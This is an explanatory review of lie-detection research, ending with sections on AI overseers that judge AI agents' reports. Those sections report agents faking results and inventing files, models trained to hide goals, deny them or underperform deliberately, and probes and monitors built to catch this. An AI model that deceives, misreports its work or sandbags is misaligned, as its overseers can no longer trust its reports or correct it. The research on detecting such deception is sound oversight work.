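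Even when the labels are correct, high accuracy may not show that a classifier can detect lies. About a quarter of the reports used a collection of hotel reviews in which the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and paid online workers wrote the fake ones. A classifier might tell them apart by learning how the two groups write, which would not help it recognise a lie by a TripAdvisor user.

*Leveraging natural language processing, machine learning, and a knowledge-grounded language model* (Miller, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested computer lie detection on US soldiers in a training exercise. The soldiers worked in teams of five to defuse simulated bombs, and two members of each team were secretly saboteurs. A computer-generated interviewer then questioned everyone. Because there were few real answers, the researchers had a language model invent 1,000 participants, half of them saboteurs,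 and trained classifiers on those. The best classifier separated the invented liars from the invented truth-tellers almost perfectly, but all the classifiers did much worse on the soldiers' answers.

They had learned how a language model imitates liars. In the published examples, the invented truthful answers are also mostly much longer than the deceptive ones, so length alone might have separated many of them. The most accurate system on the real answers, a commercial product called FranklinAsk, was right 48.7% of the time. Calling everyone truthful would have been right about 60% of the time, since three in five team members were honest. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes FranklinAsk.

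### Is there a ceiling at 70% to 75%?

Loconte and colleagues argue that verbal lie detection has an accuracy ceiling of about 70% to 75%. Besides the 74.4% for classifiers, they cite pooled figures of 70% for scoring the content of statements by hand and 71% for the cognitive approach to interviewing. These methods have little in common, so if they all reach about the same limit, the words themselves may not contain enough information for higher accuracy. The small gains from 25 years of progress in computing also suggest a limit.

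Similar averages are weak evidence for a limit, though, because they include bad classifiers and difficult datasets. Individual classifiers have scored from about 60% to 90%. Some of the high scores surely come from flawed data, but nobody has shown that sound results stop at 75%. The figure for the cognitive approach is also disputed, for the reasons given earlier.

Wrong labels could also make accuracy appear to have a ceiling. If 10% of the labels in a dataset were wrong at random, a perfect classifier would appear to be 90% accurate, and one that appeared to be 74.4% accurate would really be right about 80% of the time. Differences in who wrote the truths and the lies can make classifiers look better than they are. Both errors affect the pooled average by unknown amounts.

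To demonstrate a ceiling, researchers would need a large set of verified statements on many topics and evidence that accuracy on new speakers stops improving as they add training data and use better models. Loconte and colleagues don't claim to have done this. They say current research practices are unlikely to lift the ceiling, and propose training a single large model on all available deception data.

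Data for this research is hard to get. To build the archive described in *The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets*, Borgese, Loconte and colleagues (2026) looked for 134 datasets used in the field. They found 46 online and wrote to 82 researchers about the rest. Eleven replied, and three of those supplied data. The archive now holds 41 datasets with 387,995 statements, over 95% of them in English. In 22 of the datasets, the researchers had told people whether to lie but could not verify individual statements.

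The real limit may instead be lower than 70%. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, suspect that classifiers have succeeded mainly by relying on peculiarities of particular datasets. They asked people to argue for a given claim and to report whether they believed it. An argument counted as deceptive if the writer did not believe the claim, even if the claim was true. For example, someone who thinks the Sun goes around the Earth would be deceiving the reader by arguing that the Earth goes around the Sun.

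In these arguments, the usual linguistic cues were not significantly related to deception. Several kinds of classifier that had done well on older datasets performed close to chance. Large language models, including the larger ones, called most of the arguments truthful. When prompted to reason step by step before answering, the models leaned towards calling the arguments deceptive. Their explanations often relied on whether a claim was factually correct, which was irrelevant in this experiment.

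This is good evidence that there is no general style of lying for classifiers to find. But the task also removes much of what makes other lies detectable, because someone arguing for a claim does not have to invent an event, and honest and dishonest writers can use the same arguments. The result does not show that a false alibi would be as hard to recognise. How accurately classifiers can detect lies probably depends on the kind of lie, so a single figure for all verbal lie detection may not mean much.

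### Language models without special training

A chatbot asked whether a statement is true has usually had no training on labelled lies, so it relies on ideas about lying from the human writing it was trained on. In early tests, chatbots were strongly biased towards judging statements true. In a 2024 study by Markowitz and Hancock, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard were about as accurate as people and called nearly every statement true, even when prompted to be suspicious. The bias persisted when they were told what share of the statements were lies.

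A later model sometimes labelled far too many people as liars. In 12 studies published in 2025 as *The (In)Efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments*, Markowitz and Levine tested Google's gemini-1.5-flash on recordings of people, either with video or with sound alone. When speakers described their feelings about friends, the model classified 71.7% of the statements as true and was right about 58% of the time. When people under interrogation denied cheating, it classified over three quarters of them as lying.

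In one of the studies, the model correctly classified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can*. The average of the two is 52.7%, barely better than guessing. The model did worst on interviews that human judges get right more than 70% of the time, where its accuracy fell to 15.9% when the proportion of liars was realistic. Most of those interviewed were probably honest, so a model that labels nearly everyone a liar would be wrong about most of them.

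The more than 19,000 "AI participants" in the experiments were all the same model playing different characters, such as an FBI agent or an undergraduate, so they are not equivalent to 19,000 separate judges. Changing the character made no meaningful difference to accuracy. The model dates from 2024, so the exact figures are weak evidence of how well current models detect lies.

Accuracy can also depend heavily on the type of statement. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested language models on three datasets. Accuracy was only slightly above chance for hotel reviews and for opinions about friends, but it reached nearly 80% for testimony from real trials. The trial labels depend partly on the verdicts, so a model could score well by matching the court's judgement of who lied, even where the court was wrong. The model's training data might also have included accounts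 of some of the cases.

In their August 2026 experiment with four language models and seven theories of deception, described earlier, Markowitz and Levine also tested whether the models were more accurate when given passages from the original research. They divided 50 publications into 5,808 short passages. For each statement, a search program found the six most relevant passages from work on one theory and added them to the instructions. Accuracy was 54.5% with the passages and 54.6% without them.

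Both versions of the instructions included a summary of the theory, so the experiment shows that extracts from the research add nothing to a summary, but not whether the summary helps. The theory that recommends looking for details and complications did best, at 58.8%. This agrees with the human experiments on the detail rule, although the gain was much smaller.

The models' accuracy on interviews with people who denied cheating ranged from about 30% to 73%, depending on the theory. Some of this range may again reflect how readily each theory led the models to judge people truthful, rather than any skill at detecting lies.

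Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-6 was the most accurate of the four models, which also included gpt-4o, llama3 and deepseek-v4-flash, and the most likely to judge statements true. Much stronger models were available by the end of 2026 and may do better, but even they can't extract information that a short statement doesn't contain. None of the four models had seen examples of truths and lies from the datasets they judged, whereas the classifiers in the meta-analysis usually had.

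### When people can overrule the software

Courts and police are unlikely to let software decide alone who is lying, so accuracy also depends on how people use its verdicts. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026, tested this with 373 participants. Each read ten written accounts of events such as car accidents and operations, half of them deceptive. An AI lie detector's verdict appeared next to each account, on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to 50 (certainly true), and participants gave their own verdict on the same scale.

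The researchers simulated the detector by taking the correct answers and adding enough errors to make it right 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other. They told participants how accurate it was. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen truth gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen lie. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

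| Detector | AUC of the detector alone | AUC of participants who saw its verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 89% accurate | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 54% accurate | 0.54 | 0.57 (not significantly different) |

People who saw the good detector's verdicts would have done much better if they had copied them. The press account *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* (Setionago, 2026) reports these results as 76% and 90% accuracy, but an AUC is not a percentage of correct verdicts.

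Participants' ratings were on average 19 points closer to "true" than the detector's when it classified an account as a lie, but only 5 points closer to "lie" when it classified an account as true. For accounts classified as lies, the gap grew with the detector's confidence. The researchers suggest that people overestimate their own ability and hesitate to accuse anyone. Even participants who knew the detector was 89% accurate tended to think the average person would do slightly better.

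The effect of confidence may have a simpler explanation. A participant who ignored the detector and rated every account at 20, or probably true, would be 25 points away from an accusation at −5 and 65 points away from one at −45, and so would seem to resist confident accusations most strongly. The actual participants gave the detector some weight, since they did much better with the good one. But if they gave it only limited weight, much of the same pattern would appear without any special dislike of confident accusations. The drop in AUC does not depend on this explanation.

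In an earlier experiment from 2021, Kleinberg and Verschuere also found that people made a classifier less accurate. It was right 69% of the time by itself, but accuracy fell to about chance when people could adjust or overrule its verdicts.

Doubting an accusation can still be sensible when lies are rare. If a detector is right about 89% of both truths and lies, but only 5% of statements are lies, about 70% of its accusations are false. If the detector is only 74.4% accurate, about 87% of its accusations are false. Half the accounts in the 2026 experiment were lies, but the published instructions to participants did not include this fact. Participants used to mostly honest accounts would have had some reason to discount accusations, though less so when the detector was confident.

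Software can also make people accuse others more. Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, trained a text classifier that was more accurate than people and ran a large experiment with financial incentives. Participants rarely accused anyone without the software, but did so more often when it was available. According to Benke's *AI Increases Lie Accusations, Changing How We Trust and Detect Deception*, only 31% of participants asked for its verdict when they had the choice, but most of those followed it. Participants who asked were more likely to go along with an accusation than those who saw the verdicts without asking.

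These findings are compatible. Everyone in the 2026 experiment saw the detector's verdicts, so the experiment cannot show how often people would have made accusations without them. A detector could make people more willing to accuse someone even if they reject many of its verdicts of lying. People who choose to consult a lie detector may also already trust it more or suspect the speaker.

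## What do the findings suggest for overseers that judge other agents' statements?

Almost every speaker in the research so far has been a person, but many statements now come from AI agents. These are programs built on language models that use tools such as web browsers and code editors to carry out a task, then report what they did. Some of these reports are false. Digital Trends' *Chinese AI agents are learning the same bad habits*, a summary of a Reuters investigation, mentions a study in which agents ran into broken tools and missing files. The agents guessed answers, faked results and made up files instead of admitting failure.

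An overseer is a person or AI system that judges whether to rely on another agent's statements. The human experiments can suggest how to design an overseer, but only by inference, because the speakers in them were people. Each suggestion also has to be confirmed in tests on AI systems.

### Three meanings of "behaviour"

Judges who only watch a speaker do about as well as chance. It would be a serious mistake for overseers to take this finding as a reason to ignore what an AI agent does and concentrate on what it says, because an agent's "behaviour" can mean its manner of writing, the record of its actions, or its internal activity.

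Suppose an agent that has been editing a program reports, "All 212 tests pass."

| Meaning of "behaviour" | Example | Closest counterpart in human lie detection |
|---|---|---|
| Manner of writing | The report is brisk and confident | Demeanour |
| Record of actions | The log contains no test run after the last edit | Outside evidence, such as fingerprints or a card payment |
| Internal activity | The numbers inside the network as it writes the report, called activations | None in ordinary experiments; a polygraph is a loose comparison |

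In a written statement, only the manner of writing resembles a speaker's nervous or confident demeanour, and the resemblance is partial because text has no gaze, posture or pitch.

The record of an agent's actions is more like the physical evidence and third-party information through which people discover most of the lies they remember. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the most convincing evidence of deceptive intent is an action that contradicts what the agent claims to believe. A chatbot that only talks provides less evidence. If it says one thing and later the opposite, the overseer can't tell which statement it believes.

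Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning counts as the agent's words rather than its internal activity, because it may not match the computation that produced the answer.

Records of an agent's actions can be very informative. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents ordinary tasks and, in some runs, a hidden second task that the user had not requested. Other language models saw the agents' actions, but not their reasoning or original instructions, and rated how suspicious each step was. The best of these monitors reached an AUC of 0.977, where 0.5 is guessing. On the bell-curve model, human judges' accuracy with silent video corresponds to an AUC of about 0.51. The two tasks differ greatly, and an unrequested action can look suspicious even if nobody has lied about it. Still, people's poor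 results when judging lies from demeanour are no reason to ignore an agent's actions.

### How often is a flag right when lies are rare?

Overseers may have to assess thousands of statements, most of them honest. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 statements are lies. At the pooled rates from the 2006 meta-analysis, an average human judge would flag about 24 of the lies and about 367 of the 950 truths, so only about 6% of the flagged statements would be lies. *Semantics of Subterfuge* (2026) gives a range for human accuracy with an upper end of 60%. If a judge were that accurate on both truths and lies, still only about 7% of the flagged statements would be lies.

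A classifier with the 74.4% average accuracy that Loconte and colleagues found would do better, but only about 13% of the statements it flagged would be lies.

The same calculation works for any detector:

odds that a flag is right = (share of lies flagged ÷ share of truths flagged) × (share of lies ÷ share of truths)

When 5% of statements are lies, the last term is 5 ÷ 95, or 1 to 19. A detector therefore has to flag lies at 19 times the rate at which it flags truths for half its flags to be right. The average human judge flags lies at only 1.2 times the rate for truths, and the classifier at 2.9 times. The easiest way to reach 19 is to flag very few truths. A detector that flags 1% of truths needs to catch only 19% of lies, while one that flags 10% of truths can't reach that ratio even if it catches every lie.

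A lie detector can wrongly flag many more honest answers when the data differs from what it was trained on. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, studied a system that sends suspicious answers to trusted but expensive reviewers. Their lie detector was a probe, a classifier that uses a model's activations instead of its words, and they set it to catch 90% of lies. On the kind of data it was trained on, it wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest answers from one model and 1.9% from another. For the second model, probes trained on other datasets wrongly flagged between 43% and 67% of honest answers.

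| Judge or detector | Lies flagged (of 50) | Truths flagged (of 950) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human judge | 24 | 367 | 6% |
| Classifier, 74.4% accurate on both | 37 | 243 | 13% |
| Probe on familiar data, 1.9% false flags | 45 | 18 | 71% |
| Probe on unfamiliar data, 67% false flags | 45 | 637 | 7% |

Both probes catch the same number of lies, but on unfamiliar data a flag is about as likely to be correct as one from an average person. If only one statement in 1,000 were a lie, fewer than 5% of flags would be correct even with the better probe.

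Weak flags can still help an overseer decide what to check. An overseer who checked all 280 statements the classifier flagged would find 37 of the 50 lies, compared with about 14 in 280 statements chosen at random. But only 13% of the flagged statements are lies, so a flag doesn't justify punishing an agent or shutting it down.

Lies are sometimes common. Digital Trends also describes a simulated competition for contracts in which agents made at least one false claim in 84% to 88% of sessions. An overseer should estimate the base rate of lies separately for settings where agents gain from lying.

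### Choosing what the overseer sees

Hartwig and Bond found that human judges treat weak cues as much more reliable than they are. An overseer may likewise give a signal too much weight, so designers should measure how well the signal separates lies from truths before showing it to the overseer.

People who rely on an overseer need to measure its accuracy on the kind of statement it will judge. The research group EleutherAI learned this in a month-long lie-detection contest in July 2026. Its probes often did well on the data the group used to develop them, then fell towards chance on new data. When the group tested five of them more widely, each did worse than guessing on at least one dataset, where it gave honest answers higher deception scores than lies.

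Designers should also test the signal together with the overseer who will use it, because people who could overrule a good AI lie detector did worse than the detector alone.

Overseers should probably ignore some signals altogether. Human speakers looked more honest when they seemed competent, though how competent they seemed was almost unrelated to whether they were lying. Fluent, confident writing might mislead an overseer in the same way, since a language model can write a false report as smoothly as a true one.

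EleutherAI built a detector that removes this kind of signal. A small language model acts as the judge and works in three steps:

1. It answers the user's question itself, without seeing the suspect model's reply.
2. It rewrites the reply as a numbered list of factual claims, leaving out persona, emphasis and hedging.
3. It decides whether the reply is honest or deceptive. It does this twice, with the order of the two options swapped, to cancel any preference for the option listed first.

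The judge had about 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), while the models it assessed had 27 to 120 billion. Its average accuracy on truths and lies was 83%, compared with 68% for the contest's standard language-model judge. The new method changed several things at once, so the improvement may come more from having the judge answer the question first than from removing the style. EleutherAI also noticed anecdotally that models sometimes hedge at length before making a false claim. If that pattern is real, removing the hedging removes a useful cue. A designer could test this by comparing a judge that reads the full reply with one that reads only the claims.

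### Checking claims and asking useful questions

An overseer can check a report against records by listing its factual claims and working out what trace each would have left if it were true. For example, if an agent reports that all 212 tests pass, the log should show a test run with 212 passes after the last edit. This check doesn't depend on how the agent writes or on any theory of why it might lie, and it also catches honest mistakes.

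Checking an agent's report against records works only if the records are complete and the agent can't alter them. An agent that makes up a missing file could also make up a log. Some claims, such as the judgement that one design is better than another, leave no record. EleutherAI adds that agents on long tasks may deceive by omission or by distorting the overall picture, without stating anything clearly false. Checking each sentence of the report would miss this, so the overseer would also have to list the important events in the log and look for any that the report leaves out.

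When records don't settle the matter, an overseer can ask questions. An answer is informative if a lying agent would be much more or less likely to give it than an honest one. "Did you lie?" is a poor question if both would answer no. This is why interviewers using the human methods ask for drawings or withhold a fact they already know.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, used a similar idea at the UK's AI Security Institute. They trained models to hold a hidden belief about the user's gender and to deny knowing it. When the user asked directly, a model said it had no information. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form can depend on the speaker's gender, a model trained to believe that the user was female used the feminine. On new indirect questions like this, one version of the models showed the intended belief in 60% of cases and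 a newer version in 78%.

These questions worked because the researchers already knew what the models were hiding. An overseer without a specific suspicion would not know which translation to ask for, just as an interviewer without fingerprint evidence can't use it to test a suspect's story. Cooney and colleagues used the questions to confirm that the models held the belief, so the percentages are not detection rates for unknown lies.

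### Reporting both kinds of error

The rare-lie calculation shows why one accuracy figure is not enough. An overseer needs to know what share of lies a detector catches and what share of truths it wrongly flags at the threshold the overseer will use.

Even when two detectors have nearly the same AUC, which summarises performance over all thresholds, they can differ greatly at a particular threshold. The best probe in *Telling FIBS* had an AUC of 0.987, only 0.01 above the best monitor that read the agents' actions. But at thresholds that flagged 1% of innocent steps, the best probe for one large model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than the leading text monitor. When harmful steps are rare, this gap matters far more than the 0.01 difference in AUC.

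Small mistakes in setting the threshold can also change how many lies a probe appears to catch. An earlier team had reported that its probe caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues repeated the analysis and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

### When is a false statement from an AI system a lie?

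Researchers can tell a person when to lie, though they can't always confirm that the person obeyed. Labelling a language model's statements is harder. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind want detectors for strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. They argue that researchers don't have enough examples they can label with confidence.

A false statement may be closer to a reflex than to a planned lie. An opossum that plays dead deceives predators without planning to, and a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may have learned only to respond to the name. To tell whether a false statement is planned, researchers have to change the situation and see whether the behaviour adapts sensibly, as a poker player's bluffing does against a sceptical opponent, or stays the same, as a reflex would.

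The model may also be playing a role. One common test casts it as a Secret Service agent who must tell the US president whether a secure facility has had a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the president a false assurance, but added descriptions of its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed the situation was real.

In other cases, the instructions may change what the model believes. After the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to persuade Gemini otherwise, so its false claim to be Qwen may not have been a lie.

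Many researchers therefore take on the simpler task of detecting statements that the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive anyone. They don't have to establish a motive, but they still need to know what the model believes. This definition also counts a statement as a lie even when the full reply would hardly mislead anyone. EleutherAI gives the example of a reply that correctly places Ankara in Turkey, announces that it will now give a deceptive answer, and then places the city in Luxembourg.

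These problems matter less for an overseer that checks claims against records. A false report about software tests is worth catching whether the agent lied, guessed or got confused. The reason for the false report matters when the overseer has to predict what the agent will do next, since an agent that lied may be more likely to do it again.

### Lie detectors tested on AI systems

In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested many methods at Anthropic on five kinds of dishonest model. Two of the tests put the public version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 under pressure to answer falsely, and the other three used models trained to hide something. One of these models followed instructions written in a simple cipher, then denied knowing about them. The researchers did not let the methods learn from labelled lies in the same tests, because an overseer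 would seldom have any in practice.

A simple method did surprisingly well. The researchers quoted a model's statement back to it in a separate conversation and asked whether the text contained anything false, which gave an average AUC of 0.82. The average rose to 0.88 when they used a version of the model with extra honesty training on unrelated examples and prompted it to be honest. Probes and other more complicated methods did worse.

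The models often identified their own lies, even after being trained to tell them. But Wang and colleagues had not trained them to defend those lies in other conversations, and a model that lied more consistently might be much harder to catch this way.

The team also trained the models to be more honest, which raised their average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52%. Adding prompts that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. An overseer could therefore question a more honest version of the agent. However, these models date from 2025, and about a third of their answers were still dishonest even with both the training and the prompts.

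To estimate false alarms, Wang and colleagues ran the detectors on Claude's answers to ordinary requests. Most detectors flagged around 5% of the answers. The researchers think this could be close to the true rate of dishonest answers, since some of the flagged answers contained errors that the model could recognise. But the true rate is unknown, and if only 1% of the answers were dishonest, at most one in five of these detectors' flags would be right.

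Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors on two kinds of lie. For prompted lies, they told 31 models to answer trivia questions honestly or falsely, using only questions each model had answered correctly without pressure. For trained lies, they built 13 models with hidden behaviours, such as making up academic citations or deliberately doing badly at mathematics. These models acknowledged the behaviour in their reasoning but denied it in their answers.

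One detector was a language model that read the suspect model's reasoning as well as its answer. Another, the Apollo probe, read the suspect model's activations during the answer. The Did-You-Lie probe read them while the suspect model was answering whether it had just lied. The fourth detector looked for an unusual pattern in how strongly the suspect model leaned towards yes or no on 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The table gives the median accuracy of the last three, averaged over truths and lies, with AUC in brackets.

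| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 85% (0.91) | 52% (0.75) |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 81% (0.87) | 65% (0.75) |
| Unrelated questions | 85% (0.93) | 50% (0.62) |

The detector that read the reasoning remained 82% accurate on trained lies. The comparison favours this detector, because the researchers kept only examples in which the hidden belief was visible in the reasoning. They had no better way to confirm that the models were lying, but this selection means the test can't show how well the detector would work on a model that doesn't write down what it is hiding.

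Some of the Apollo probe's drop in accuracy may come from its threshold. Under the bell-curve model, a probe with its AUC of 0.75 would be about 68% accurate at the best threshold, but its actual accuracy was 52%. The Did-You-Lie probe had the same AUC and was 65% accurate. Even 68% would be far below the probes' accuracy on prompted lies.

The Did-You-Lie probe was still 85% accurate when researchers instructed models, rather than training them, to hide the user's gender. Its failure on the trained models therefore seems to come from the training rather than the subject of the lie. For an overseer, a detector's success on lies that a researcher asked for is poor evidence that it will catch lies a model learned to tell.

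*Telling FIBS*, from October 2026, reports much better results for probes. The researchers trained them on about 153,000 conversations, most of which contained statements that someone could identify as true or false from the conversation itself. Some of the new probes also read several layers of the network and many words at a time. The researchers tested the probes on eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues' work.

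On five of the eight, the AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997. In one test, two models gave the same denial of the same goal, but one was telling the truth and the other was lying. Once the models' reasoning was removed, the transcripts were structurally identical, so an overseer could not tell from the words which model was lying. A probe distinguished the lie from the true denial with an AUC of 0.995.

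This is strong evidence that activations can contain information that the visible words do not. But the researchers kept only lies that a reader of the models' reasoning had flagged and honest denials that it had not flagged, which may have made the cases unusually clear. A much simpler signal did about as well as the probe, with a median AUC of 0.913 compared with 0.908. To get this signal, the researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and measured how strongly it leaned towards admitting a lie, even when it would still deny lying.

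The probes did worst on a model trained to underperform at mathematics, with an AUC of 0.63. The AUC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. The researchers suspect that, without the example, the model didn't believe it had the goal it was denying. They warn that false positives may still be a problem in real use.

Overseers might also influence how developers train models. Cundy and Gleave (2025) found in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* that training with a lie detector can produce either honesty or concealment, depending partly on the detector's accuracy.

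### Where the comparison with people fails

Language models have no nerves, and their written answers have no gaze or fidgeting for an overseer to misread. Smith and colleagues point out that interrogation works on people, to the extent it does, because liars are more likely to feel stressed. They ask whether lying models have any comparable internal process that a detector could rely on. An overseer may lose little from the absence of nerves, though, since even the smugglers on the ferry who felt nervous did not look more nervous than other passengers.

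An overseer can also question a model in ways that are impossible with a human suspect, who remembers the last interview and may prepare for the next. With access to the model, an overseer can restart from the same point in a conversation, ask the same question many times, or change one detail and compare the answers. Wang and colleagues found that taking four answers from a model with a hidden objective, and checking whether any was honest, worked about as well as taking one answer after applying their best honesty method. Repeated questioning helps only if the overseer can recognise the honest answer, and it fails if the model tells the same lie every time.

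Repeated access could also give an overseer a baseline, which judges lack when they assess a stranger. Someone who hears a nurse for the first time can't tell whether her voice is higher than usual. An overseer can collect thousands of a model's statements that records have confirmed, and compare each new statement with those.

Human judges also can't count on knowing what a stranger knows, whereas language models learn from much of the same text. EleutherAI tested this with 120 trivia questions, to which a model always replied that it was sorry but didn't know the answer. The reply was false for half the questions, which the model had earlier answered correctly five times out of five. Three other language models could partly tell the false denials from the true ones, with AUCs between 0.66 and 0.76. They seem to have used their own knowledge as a guide. Whether one judge could answer a question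 predicted whether the denial was false, with an AUC of about 0.82. The method should work less well when the agent knows things the overseer doesn't, which is often when oversight matters most.

An overseer with access to a model's activations may have to consider which situation the model is in. In *Telling FIBS*, researchers trained one model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company and deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. Their probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers while wrongly flagging 2% of honest ones. When free users asked about the same goal, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. The researchers suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when it talks to free users. An overseer who tested it only as a free user would not see the behaviour and would find almost no internal sign of a lie.
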